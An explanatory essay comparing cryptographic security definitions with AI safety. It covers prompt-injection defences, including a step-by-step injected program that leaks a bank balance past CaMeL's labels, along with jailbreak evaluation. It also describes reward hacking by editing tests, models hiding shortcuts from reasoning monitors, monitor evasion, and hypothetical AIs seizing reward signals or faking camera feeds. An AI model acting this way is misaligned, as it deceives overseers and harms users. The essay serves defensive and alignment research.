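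The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The true rule must belong to the known class and stay the same after training. If even the best rule in the class is wrong 1% of the time, the unavoidable errors and rejections can be on the order of 10%. The classifier must also receive its inputs in batches, because otherwise an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it indefinitely. Neural networks also have a very large d. If it were a million, the same guarantee would take about a trillion labelled examples. In a small experiment, a version of the algorithm trained on lower-case handwritten letters mostly rejected capitals, but this doesn't establish a guarantee for a modern model.

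Abstaining is also a different goal from resisting small changes to an image. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), a follow-up, acknowledges that its algorithms are not robust to such changes, but they may decline to label an altered image instead of mislabeling it.

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) asked when a defence is possible if both sides have limited computing power. Their defender publishes a classifier and a rule for flagging suspicious inputs. The defence works if, for every attacker, the classifier gets most of the attacker's inputs right or the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate from ordinary inputs. They proved that every learnable classification task has either such a defence or a single attack that fools every defender, provided that the winning side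 has roughly the square of the other side's resources.

The result is elegant, but its guarantees are weak. With one choice of constants, the defence can be wrong on a quarter of the attacker's inputs, and a difference of one in 20,000 between the flagging rates counts as noticeable. The result also depends on the kind of task. For tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text, the three researchers used cryptographic assumptions to construct an example with neither the attack nor the defence when the gap in resources is slightly smaller.

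### The AIOracle games

In 2026 a group of cryptographers and security researchers proposed a much broader definition, meant to cover classifiers, chatbots and agents (models that carry out tasks by operating other software). They call such a system an AIOracle. In its learning phase, it builds a model from data over several rounds. In its inference phase, it takes a prompt and some context, such as a web page, and produces a result, which for an agent is a program to run.

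The definition depends on a test, written φ, that takes the prompt, the context and the result and decides whether the result is correct, useful and harmless. An AIOracle is p-complete if its results pass the test with probability at least p when nobody interferes. In the security game, the adversary chooses the prompt. Depending on the threat model, it may also see the model, send it queries, tamper with its training data or supply the context. It wins if the result fails the test:

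Advantage = Pr[the adversary wins] − (1 − p)

If a system fails 2% of the time on its own and an adversary can make it fail 30% of the time, the adversary's advantage is 0.28. The game excludes trivial wins, such as training the model to say that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can.

The framework's designers also prove a theorem about systems with two parts, a "creative" AIOracle that proposes a result and a "boring" one that accepts or rejects it. For example, the first might be responsible for usefulness and the second for harmlessness. The combined system can fail only if one of the parts does, so its failure rate is at most the sum of theirs. If the parts are 98% and 97% complete, the whole is at least 95% complete. The adversary's advantages add up in the same way. The designers suggest that the creative part write its programs so that the boring part can formally verify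 them before anyone runs them.

This makes it possible to study the two parts separately, but the theorem assumes that the checker is already secure. Cryptographic assumptions imply that a filter much weaker than the model it guards cannot detect every harmful prompt, at least if someone has built the model to cooperate with the attacker. (This does not show that an honestly trained model is open to the same attack.)

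The larger difficulty is that nobody can compute φ, as the designers say. Anyone can check a supposed forgery in the security game for signatures by using the public key, but the referee in the AIOracle game has to know whether an answer is useful and harmless. The definition therefore has the form of a security game but no way to decide who won. The theorem about combining parts remains true, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether either part is secure.

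The designers' most precise result concerns the confidentiality of training data, a goal they could state exactly. An adversary prepares n − 1 training examples and two candidates for the last one. A referee picks one candidate at random and trains the model on the completed set. The adversary then sees the model and guesses which candidate was used. The training data counts as confidential if no adversary guesses correctly with probability above ½ + ε.

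Now let the model learn to tell cats from dogs, and swap the labels in the training data one at a time. Each swap replaces a single example, so it changes the chance of any given answer by at most 2ε. After n swaps every cat has the label "dog", and a model that learns from its data should give the opposite answers. The n small changes must add up to that reversal, so the model's accuracy is at most

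½ + nε

This is the hybrid argument that Goldwasser and Micali used for encryption. It assumes that the learning method works equally well however the names are assigned to the animals. If ε is negligible, as cryptographers would require, the classifier does little better than a coin toss. The designers conclude that confidentiality conflicts with usefulness, and suggest keeping confidential data out of training or treating its disclosure as a failure of φ.

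With 10,000 examples, the bound allows 95% accuracy as long as ε is at least 0.000045. Learning from data therefore rules out the near-perfect secrecy of encryption, but not a very small leak per example, which is the kind of leak differential privacy was designed to measure.

### Prompt injection and the flow of information

An agent that reads emails or web pages may obey instructions it finds there as if they came from its user. This is called prompt injection, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers proposed several formal definitions of security against it.

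*AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, contains the most literal security games. In its prompt-injection game, the referee picks a random string, and the attacker adds text to a document asking the model to output that string. The attack succeeds if the string appears in the model's answer. Anyone can check this, but it only measures whether a particular attack works. Two similar games cover disclosing someone else's records and misusing tools.

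Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, argue that an instruction's text alone doesn't determine whether it is an attack. "Delete this file" is legitimate if it comes from the user and serves the user's task. Their definition of security requires that the agent pursue an authorized objective, that each action serve that objective, that instructions come from authenticated sources, and that information go only where permissions allow. Checking these conditions requires knowing which input caused an action and what the agent was trying to achieve. They represent this knowledge with ideal functions that may be impossible to implement perfectly, so the definition is broad but hard to enforce.

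Other researchers track where information comes from instead of judging what it means. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and as secret or public. Once an untrusted email has entered the model's context, FIDES can refuse to let the agent send mail to an outside address. With suitable rules, it stopped every prompt injection in a standard benchmark.

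Labels can miss indirect leaks, though. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe one in CaMeL, another defence that uses labels. An injected program could tell an attacker whether a bank balance is above some threshold:

1. Set A and B to "true".
2. If the balance is above the threshold, set A to "false".
3. If A is "true", set B to "false".
4. If B is "true", email the attacker.

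CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it. If the balance is high, the second step changes A and marks it, so the program skips the third step. B stays unchanged and unmarked, so the program sends the email. If the balance is low, B becomes "false" and the program sends no email. The attacker can therefore tell whether the balance is high by whether the email arrives.

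Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that no program written in it can leak secrets in this way, even if a model writes the program while the agent is running. The theorem still allows an attacker to learn whether a program finishes, which usually reveals little. But CaMeL runs inside an ordinary retry loop that nobody tracks, so an attacker could extract a whole secret one bit at a time, much as Bleichenbacher did with a server's error messages.

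### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

A strict ban on information flow rules out some useful agents. Suppose Alice wants her agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker can ask for a meeting too, so what he receives depends on her private data. Dongol's definition, published in November 2026, allows this. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attack on it lets someone distinguish two possible values of the user's data only when some input to the reference agent would also let him distinguish them.

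Under this definition, an email that tricks the agent into sending the calendar causes no violation, since a genuine request would have revealed the same information. An email that makes the agent add a password reset code causes a violation, because the reference agent never sends the code. Like semantic security, the definition compares what an adversary can learn in two situations.

Dongol's main theorem concerns a "fence", a rule that withdraws certain tools from an agent. Suppose Alice asks for a summary of an email, and her agent has already looked up her account number. The email contains an injection, an instruction to open a web address that includes the number, which would reveal it to the site's owner. Under the theorem, the agent is secure whatever plan it follows if, as soon as it reads untrusted text, a trusted program permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could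 use. If the program withdraws them later, the model could follow the injected instruction first.

Asking Alice for permission is less reliable. If she approves use of the email tool, an injected message can use up the approval before her own is sent. If she approves the exact text, an injected message goes through only when it matches that text. The text the attacker receives then looks normal, but it arrives one step early, so he can learn from the timing whether the private data matched her reply.

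The theorem about fences covers every way the model might misread text as instructions, so it holds even for a model that obeys everything it reads. Spotlighting, a defence that combines marks on untrusted text with instructions not to obey it, has no such guarantee because the worst possible model ignores the marks.

The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, and that when the model obeys an injection does not depend on secrets or refusals. It covers leaks but not injections that make an agent do damage without revealing anything. It also requires a plan fixed in advance, which excludes agents whose model chooses every step. Combining agents that are secure separately can also produce an insecure one. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent that can only read email is secure, and so is one that can only fetch web pages, but an agent with both abilities leaks secrets.

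### Harm without a definition

All of these theorems replace the general aim of safety with a precisely defined failure: a changed label, a wrong label that the classifier did not withhold, or a secret that reaches an outsider. The results on agents also have the advantage of assuming very little about the model, because they restrict the software around it. But an exact goal is not enough to make a theorem useful, as the small ball shows.

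There is no such goal for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developers forbid. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition. To decide whether an attack had worked, researchers first searched the model's answers for certain phrases, then began asking another language model to judge them. These judges often count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters answers the way the judge does can score almost perfectly and still fail on prompts the judge gets wrong.

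It is also unclear which attacks a definition should exclude. Asking a model to repeat a harmful passage makes it produce harmful text but reveals no new weakness. Other attackers use role-play or very long prompts, or train the model further, and there is no natural limit, comparable to the small ball, that covers all these attacks. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences while both the goal and the attacker's powers remain so vague.

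Tracking how information flows protects the user from outsiders, so it doesn't solve this problem. If a user persuades a model to explain how to make a weapon, the instruction comes from an authorized person and the answer goes only to them, so none of the user's secrets leak.

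## The argument from cryptography to a theory of agency

Controls on information flow are not designed for misalignment, where nobody attacks the model and the danger comes from the ends it pursues. Some researchers think misalignment calls for what cryptography gained in 1982, a definition that covers every case at once. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Patches fail under strong optimization pressure, which is a powerful search for whatever scores well on some measure.
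2. Cryptographers faced such a search, carried out by attackers, and escaped the cycle of attack and patch by adopting general definitions.
3. Misalignment involves the same kind of search, either in the training that shapes an AI system or in what the system does afterwards.
4. Therefore AI needs a general formal account of goals and optimization.

The conclusion calls for a unified theory of agency, a single set of definitions that would apply to any agent. The rival proposal is to define each kind of failure separately in its own threat model, as cryptographers did.

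### Penalizing a model's reasoning

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Sometimes a model finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the task, such as editing the tests its code has to pass. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the shortcut often appears in that reasoning, where developers can look for it.

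Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, unconnected to any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%. But features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts taken at the start. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's comparison with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader. Talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite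 this case to explain why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

A simple calculation explains why this might happen in general. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers a model that earns a reward for finishing a task and pays a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule pays when

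(reward for breaking it) − (chance of detection) × (penalty) > (reward for respecting it)

Suppose the model gets a reward of 10 for breaking the rule and 6 for respecting it, and loses 20 if the monitor catches it. Breaking the rule then has the higher expected reward as long as the monitor catches fewer than 20% of violations. A developer can improve the monitor until it catches 30%, which removes the incentive. But further training may make the model better at evading the monitor, and once detection falls below 20%, the incentive returns. Baum concludes that more training can make a model less safe, and that improving the monitor leads to a "high-stakes cat-and-mouse game". Separate safety training may not help, because a model that can recognize it can learn to respect the rules only during that training.

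The evidence from real models is mixed. OpenAI discovered that its graders had read the reasoning during some of its recent models' training, much as in Google's run. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

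So patches don't always fail, and the first premise is too strong. A narrower version is easier to defend. If a developer penalizes the visible sign of a failure, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by hiding the sign, and the developer can't tell which has happened by looking for the sign.

### Yudkowsky's security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people designing advanced AI should adopt the habits of cryptographers. The security expert Bruce Schneier contrasts engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security specialists, who think about how to make them fail. A bridge builder needs to find one design that stands up, but a cryptographer needs a design that defeats every attack an opponent can think of, which is harder to achieve and harder to confirm.

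Yudkowsky's main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of a generally intelligent agent that maximizes a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the programmers would control the signal and use it to train the agent. Nick Hay, a student of his, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the signal from the programmers. This behavior follows from the definition, which is why Yudkowsky values the definition. When someone finds a flaw in an informal proposal, its author can always answer that he meant something else, but AIXI is defined too precisely for that answer.

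In another case, Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for improving its compression of what it observes would do science and create art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would earn more reward by arranging to receive long encrypted strings of 0s, followed by the key. The strings would look random and impossible to compress until the key arrived, and the AI could then compress them to almost nothing.

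Yudkowsky also warns against adding complications in the hope of safety. The German Enigma machine included a reflector, which sent each letter back through the wheels a second time. This made the cipher more complicated but also meant that no letter could encrypt to itself, which helped codebreakers a great deal. He would like safety proposals to be simple enough to reason about mathematically.

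These examples are good arguments for exact statements and hostile reviewers, but they give less support to the idea that safety needs a general theory. Hay needed an exact description of only one agent, and Yudkowsky found the flaw in the compression idea without defining agency.

### Wentworth's true names

John Wentworth makes the positive case for a general theory in his 2022 essay *Why Agent Foundations?* He starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that a proxy for something valuable stops being a good proxy once people optimize for it. In his story, Soviet planners reward a factory for the number of nails it makes and get tiny, useless ones. They then reward it for total weight and get lumps of steel.

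Wentworth expects two such failures in an AI trained on human judgements of good and bad. People sometimes approve of bad things, so the AI learns to make things look good. Even if the judgements were perfect, the AI might learn a goal that matches them only in training. Evolution similarly selected people for having children, but people invented condoms. In both cases, the AI's behavior looks fine at first, and the problem becomes serious only when the AI optimizes hard.

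He argues that Goodhart's law is not inevitable. Some mathematical definitions capture an idea so well that no amount of optimization separates the two, and he calls these "True Names". His example is a device that leaks a radio signal. Its designers ensure that the signal has zero correlation with the data inside, but an adversary recovers the data with more complicated statistics. If the designers had ensured zero mutual information instead, no adversary could have learned anything about the data from the signal.

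For example, suppose the secret X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks Y = X².

| X | Y | X × Y | Probability of this pair | Probability if X and Y were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 |

The correlation is zero if the average of X × Y equals the average of X times the average of Y. Here both are 0, so a designer who checks only the correlation finds no leak. But an adversary who sees Y = 0 knows that X is 0, and one who sees Y = 1 knows that it isn't.

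Mutual information measures how far the actual probabilities are from what they would be if X and Y were independent. For each pair, divide the actual probability by the independent one and take the logarithm to base 2. The ratios are 1.5, 3 and 1.5, and the average of their logarithms is

(0.585 + 1.585 + 0.585) / 3 ≈ 0.92 bits

The secret contains only 1.58 bits, so the signal reveals more than half of it. Mutual information is zero only when X and Y are independent, which is Shannon's condition for perfect secrecy.

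One reader objected that zero mutual information is impossible to achieve in a physical device, or even to confirm. If two independent fair coins happen to land heads, heads, tails on three tosses each, the sample suggests that they share information. (It suggests 0.92 bits, as it happens.) Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about proxies that are badly wrong in some places, and that a proxy which is slightly wrong everywhere does little harm. Let u be the true value of each option and v a proxy that is never more than ε away from it. If a is the best option according to v, and b is the best in truth, then

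u(a) ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε

Choosing the option that scores best on the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε of true value, however thorough the search. The number of nails was a reasonable proxy for usefulness among the kinds of nails factories were already making, but a terrible one across all the kinds they could make.

His reply works for secrecy. If a device leaks a millionth of a bit about a secret coin toss, even an adversary with unlimited computing power can't guess the toss correctly more than about 50.06% of the time, though the leaks can add up if the device is used repeatedly. But the reader also pointed out that engineers never know a physical device completely and have only a sample of its behaviour. Another reader more usefully distinguished two ways designers can fail. An adversary may make clever use of a leak they know about, or the device may leak in a way they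 don't know about, such as through vibration. A true name prevents only the first kind of failure.

### Public-key encryption fails the test

A bigger problem with Wentworth's example is that public-key encryption gets the worst possible score on his test. The receiver has to be able to recover the message, so a given ciphertext under a given public key can stand for only one message. In the toy scheme with N = 77, the ciphertext 73 always means 1. If the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, the mutual information between the bit and the ciphertext is one bit, the same as if the sender had not encrypted it. With large primes, it is still one bit, yet the scheme is semantically secure if the quadratic residuosity assumption is true.

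Mutual information can't distinguish this scheme from no encryption because it ignores the work needed to extract the information. Goldwasser and Micali had to replace it with a definition that limits the adversary's computing power. If that definition is a true name, it names something different, and it holds up only under a limited amount of optimization pressure. It also relies on an assumption that somebody may refute.

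Secrecy therefore has at least two good definitions, one for unlimited adversaries and one for efficient ones, and neither covers tampering. Wentworth is right that definitions can withstand enormous pressure, but the example gives no reason to expect each intuitive idea to have a single definition, or definitions of different ideas to come from a single theory.

### From an apple to a world model

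Wentworth has another argument for a single theory that doesn't depend on the radio example. He thinks anyone who tries to define human values, obedience, or what it would mean for a trained model to have a hidden goal soon has to define optimization, goals, world models and abstraction as well.

He illustrated this with a dialogue about Alice and Bob, who both want the same apple. Suppose "wanting" means having a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome. In the standard theory, the function's inputs are variables in Alice's model of the world. Something has to connect the variable for the apple to the real apple, or Alice might be satisfied by a change in her own beliefs. Another reader thought this was pedantic, since a programmer could write down who owns the apple and give Alice a point if it's hers. That would work for a puzzle about sharing, but not for an AI that learns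 its own model of the world, because nobody has written down which part of the model is the apple.

Wentworth also argues that related concepts help confirm one another. Physicists trust their definition of force partly because it fits well with mass and acceleration. If he is right, separate definitions of AI failures would be hard to write and harder to check, because each would implicitly depend on the same undefined ideas.

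Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme is one of the most developed attempts at a general theory of agency. Kosoy evaluates an agent by its regret, which is how much less reward it gets than it could have got if it had known its environment from the start. A theorem showing that regret stays small in every environment of some broad class would be general in much the same way as semantic security, which covers all efficient adversaries.

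Ordinary learning theory can't give such a theorem if some mistakes are irreversible, because an agent can't learn by trial and error to avoid a mistake it can't recover from. Kosoy has proved bounds for agents that can hand decisions to a human adviser who avoids such mistakes. Another obstacle is that the real world is more complicated than any hypothesis an agent could hold. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a theory in which the agent works with ranges of probabilities and prepares for the worst case. Suppose a bet costs 4 and pays 10 if a coin lands heads, and the agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 30% and 70%. If the chance is 30%, the bet loses 1 on average, so the agent declines it.

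These theorems are about idealized agents. Small regret is also desirable only if the agent is earning what people want it to earn, so the programme needs a formal account of how an agent could work out its user's goals.

### Christiano's failure stories

In 2021, Paul Christiano described a method that begins without definitions. He wanted to avoid AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He would propose a way of training AI, look for a plausible story in which it leads to such a system, and revise the proposal if he found one.

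One proposal was to train a model to predict what a set of cameras would show after each possible plan, and to have people rate the predicted videos. In Christiano's story, the model understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that takes control of the cameras without anyone noticing and makes them show a fiction that people rate more highly than any real future.

Christiano next gave the raters AI assistants to point out what they had missed. In the story where this proposal fails, the model has information about events outside the cameras' view, such as what a computer is doing, but the assistants have no way to extract it. So he proposed searching for models of the world that people could understand. In the story against that proposal, a model simulates the world atom by atom and never forms human concepts. Christiano found a flaw in this story, because a computer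 can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But a more complicated version seemed to avoid the flaw, so he went back to revising the proposal.

This resembles the old cycle of propose, break and revise, but it is much faster because nobody has to build the system and a single story can rule out a whole family of designs. Christiano thinks modern cryptography began similarly, as stories about how someone might learn a secret gradually turned into definitions such as semantic security. He put the chance of finding a training method with no plausible failure story at 25% to 50%. He did not expect a proof of safety, and thought much experimental work would still be needed.

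Wei Dai, who had spotted the predictable starting value in SSH's encryption, said the comparison with cryptography had made him much more pessimistic and asked why it hadn't done the same to Christiano. In an earlier comment, Dai had argued that it took decades to refine security into definitions like indistinguishability under adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, and then to find schemes that met them. He expected alignment to take even longer, because AI concepts are harder to define and experiment on. He also worried that ideas which were only roughly right could do more harm than good, by making people feel safe enough to build and use more dangerous systems.

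The dates support him, since Diffie and Hellman proposed public-key encryption 22 years before Cramer and Shoup's scheme. Dai also said that all the earliest public-key algorithms in use had been broken. That is too strong if he meant that someone found an efficient way to undo RSA itself, but it is true of the format in which web servers used RSA.

Christiano answered that he wasn't sure, and that he might become more pessimistic if he worked through real cases of analyses that had been wrong in subtle ways. His impression was that theorists could usually describe attacks on practical systems in advance, and that the systems failed mostly because nobody cared enough to fix them. (He also doubted how closely alignment resembles security in the first place.)

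Both of them can find support in the record. Web servers went on leaking decryptions long after theorists had defined the danger, which fits Christiano's explanation. But it took years for anyone to report the mistake in OCB2's proof or the attack that SSH's proof had left out. Those delays had little to do with priorities, and Christiano's method depends on people noticing such flaws.

### The case for separate definitions

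Dai and Christiano disagreed about how long it takes to develop good definitions. People who favour piecemeal threat models can accept either answer and still object to the argument's conclusion, because the argument uses "general" in two senses. Cryptography's definitions are general because each covers every strategy an efficient adversary might use. The theory in the conclusion would have to be general in a different sense, covering every agent and every goal. Cryptographers never had a theory of that kind and instead wrote a separate security game for each task.

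Cryptographers also did not need a theory of the adversary, because a security proof holds whatever the attacker wants and however he thinks. The cryptographic counterpart to a theory of agency would have been a theory of what attackers value and how they model the system they attack. If Goldwasser and Micali had waited for one, they would not have defined semantic security in 1982.

It is possible to define an AI failure in the same style. Take the one in Google's training run. Give a model tasks in which a hidden check reveals whether it took a shortcut, let a monitor read its reasoning, and measure

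Hidden failure rate = Pr[the model takes a shortcut and the monitor does not flag it]

A training method preserves monitoring if this rate is at most ε higher after training than before. The run that Google described would fail for any small ε. The definition applies whatever the model's goals are, even if it has none. Applying it requires a reliable way to recognize a shortcut. Testers can arrange this for tasks they design, but not for every task a model will be given in use.

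Researchers have begun to write formal accounts of this kind. Baum's inequality covers one failure, in which training favours violations that a monitor misses. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make some of a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training setups. The framework should help developers find out which pressures spread misaligned traits without first settling what a goal is.

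Separate definitions also have practical advantages. People can use each one as soon as it exists, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others, whereas a mistake in the foundations of a unified theory would affect everything built on it. Wentworth could reply that separate definitions only seem independent, because words like "shortcut" and "deceive" already assume some idea of what a system is trying to do. This objection is only partly true of the hidden failure rate, since a program can check whether someone has edited a test file, but it is stronger against a definition of deception.

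### Failures nobody has named

The most serious objection to piecemeal threat models is that people can write definitions only for failures they have thought of. Semantic security left out chosen-ciphertext attacks, and for years nobody noticed that authenticated encryption needed a definition. Wentworth similarly argues that people might stumble on an alignment method that works, but without the right definition they could also get it wrong and not find out until too late.

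Something like this has already happened with AI. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what its written reasoning shows than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test that measures such control did not exist yet. A developer who relied on reading the model's reasoning would have been assuming that this control was limited, which nobody had thought to check.

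A unified theory would help only if it could identify failures that its authors had not imagined. Semantic security did this for leaks by using an adversary without the ciphertext as its standard, which nobody has to describe in detail. To do the same for misalignment, a theory would have to compare an AI system with one that does what its developers intended. A formal account of goals would be most useful for defining what they intended. Dongol's reference agent, which never obeys instructions in untrusted text, is a modest example of such a standard for one kind of attack.

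Canetti's framework can express almost any security goal, but a designer who uses it can still forget a requirement, as in Rogaway's example of vote-selling. A general theory of agents could have the same weakness. Researchers could use it to describe a failure once they had noticed it, and perhaps to prove theorems that rule out many others, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a failure.

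### Does a theory of agents need experiments?

If a unified theory is worth having, researchers need a way to tell whether they have found the right one. The people looking for it call their field agent foundations, and they disagree with their critics about whether experiments can help.

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, writes that "it's hard to even think of how experiments would be relevant" to his work. Powerful agents don't exist yet, building them for an experiment would be too dangerous, and he thinks current models don't display what he wants to understand. He compares the field to the theory of computation. Alan Turing worked out what computers can and can't do in 1936 without running experiments, and people invented programming languages before there were computers to run them. Altair thinks researchers already have enough experience of agents and only need to understand it.

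A long reply to Altair pointed out that researchers do have agents to study, namely people and current AI models. If a theory sheds no light on either, there is little reason to trust its claims about future systems. The critic added that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition. Another commenter cited Einstein's thought experiments, Turing machines and information theory in response, and observed that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic replied that those ideas succeeded because people later tested them against the world.

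*Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) had already proposed a way to combine theory and experiment. Researchers could deliberately produce deception and similar failures in small models, where they are safe to study, and build a general theory from the results. The author agrees that only theory can be general enough to cover systems that don't exist yet, but thinks theories have always needed a large base of evidence.

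Cryptography's history partly supports each side. Goldwasser and Micali ran no experiments, and theorists defined adaptive attacks before anyone had carried one out on a web server. But these theorists had a steady supply of broken schemes to study, including Lipton's attack on mental poker. They could also test a definition on paper by looking for a scheme that satisfied it but was obviously insecure, as Sloan did with Goldwasser and Micali's original version of semantic security. Researchers in agent foundations can similarly test a proposed definition of a goal by looking for a system that satisfies it but plainly has no goal. Existing AI models are an easy source of such systems, so even a purely mathematical field has reason to examine them.

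A field can depend on both reasoning and evidence, as cryptography does. Its definitions came from reasoning, and its confidence in hardness assumptions came from decades of failed attacks. When the argument resumed in June 2026, a LessWrong contributor divided the two too sharply. The contributor claimed that it is meaningless to call for "more empirical grounding" in agent foundations, because either the field can succeed without experiments and doesn't need them, or it can't and isn't really a field. On this view, both camps can agree that some of the work is bad and would be better with more evidence, but for incompatible reasons.

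*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, which appeared five days later and is marked by its author as under major revision, describes the position more fairly. In its account, the goal seems so distant that no progress so far makes it feel closer, but nobody has shown that it is impossible, and people just fail and give up. The author would welcome a principled refutation, since attempting one might either settle the matter or reveal an untried direction.

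Cryptographers have proved that several of their goals are impossible. Barak and his colleagues, for example, proved that no obfuscator can turn every program into a virtual black box. They could prove this because the goal had an exact definition. Agent foundations does not yet have an agreed definition of its own goal, so no one can prove that goal impossible in the same way.

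## Where the comparison with misaligned AI fails

Even if researchers agreed on a formal definition of goals, proving an AI system safe would differ from proving a cipher secure. The adversary has a different origin, people can't state the goal as exactly, and the defender may have less computing power than the system. Developers find AI systems by search instead of designing them for analysis, the systems act in an open world, and people may have less time to learn from failures. Researchers have at least a partial answer to each difference.

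### An adversary that developers might never create

Cryptographers have no control over whether eavesdroppers exist, whereas AI developers build the system they are afraid of and so might avoid creating an adversary at all. This was Christiano's reason for doubting that alignment resembles security. He wasn't sure that avoiding an adversary is the same sort of problem as resisting one.

One reader made a similar objection to Wentworth's example of a device that leaks a radio signal. The reader argued that keeping secrets from a hostile listener is like containing an AI that has already turned against people, whereas Wentworth hopes to build one that never does. A commenter who had been defending Wentworth conceded the point but thought it made the task easier, because a system on its developers' side won't search for every tiny flaw in their definitions.

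A critic of Yudkowsky argues that the security mindset is misleading when applied to AI training. A filter that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers switch to the 1% that get through. But a training method that produces a well-behaved AI 99% of the time will keep doing so, because the training process doesn't search for weaknesses in the method.

An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then repeat whatever worked. A developer who trains 100 systems with a method that works 99% of the time has the same 63% chance of producing at least one bad system, but on average 99 of them will be fine. That is less reassuring the more harm one bad system can do.

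Another commenter replied that training is a search through programs for one that scores well, and that this search may find a deceptive program even if nobody intended it to. Developers would then need a security mindset when they choose what to reward, before any adversary exists. The critic accepted that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once built, so the two mainly disagreed about how often ordinary training would produce one.

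In one run, Google accidentally penalized written reasoning, and shortcuts that went unmentioned scored better than those that were mentioned. This suggests that a monitor can fail even when the system isn't hostile. A security definition covers this case because it depends on how often an adversary succeeds, whatever its motives. But the definition may be too strict, since it requires protection against the best attack that any efficient algorithm could find, while training moves in small steps and may never come near that attack. Developers who insisted on it might reject a method that would have worked.

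### Saying what people want

Goldwasser and Micali could give secrecy an exact definition because they required only that a ciphertext reveal nothing about its message. Goldwasser later became interested in alignment and found it defined as agreement with human values. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, she says she doesn't know what that means, since human values "seem to be a moving target".

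Developers could aim for something narrower than human values. Boaz Barak, who helped prove that general virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that an AI should comply with a written specification instead of pursuing human welfare as it understands it. Where the specification is clear, the AI should follow it exactly, and elsewhere it should do what ordinary people, such as a jury, would find reasonable. He accepts that such an AI would not disobey orders even for good moral reasons. "Reasonable" is no more exact than "human values", but it matters only where the specification is unclear, and developers can test compliance with the rest.

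Not misleading an overseer is narrower still, and researchers could define part of it in the style of a security game. Take a class of questions that some model of a given size answers reliably, and measure

Misleading rate = Pr[the model under test, of the same size, answers wrongly]

This definition counts both lies and careless mistakes, so nobody has to determine what the model intended. It has to refer to a whole class of questions, because a model can get any single yes-or-no question right by always saying "yes" or always saying "no". Rogaway met the same difficulty with hash functions. The definition doesn't cover questions without a right answer, or a model that misleads people by choosing which true things to tell them.

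Some researchers define an AI's goal in terms of human judgment so that they don't have to define human values. They call an answer to a hard question correct if a long hypothetical procedure, which consults human judgment at many small steps, would have produced it. Human judgment is then an oracle, like the decryption oracle in a chosen-ciphertext attack. This makes the goal exact, but the answers are only as good as the judgments. Dai worries that a powerful AI could push people, or simulations of them, into unfamiliar situations where their judgment fails.

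### Overseers without a secret key

The receiver in Goldwasser and Micali's scheme knows the factors of N, so she can quickly decrypt messages that an attacker with far more computers can't. An AI's overseer has no such advantage and may be weaker than the AI. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses cryptographic assumptions to argue that filters outside a model can't reliably make up for the overseer's disadvantage.

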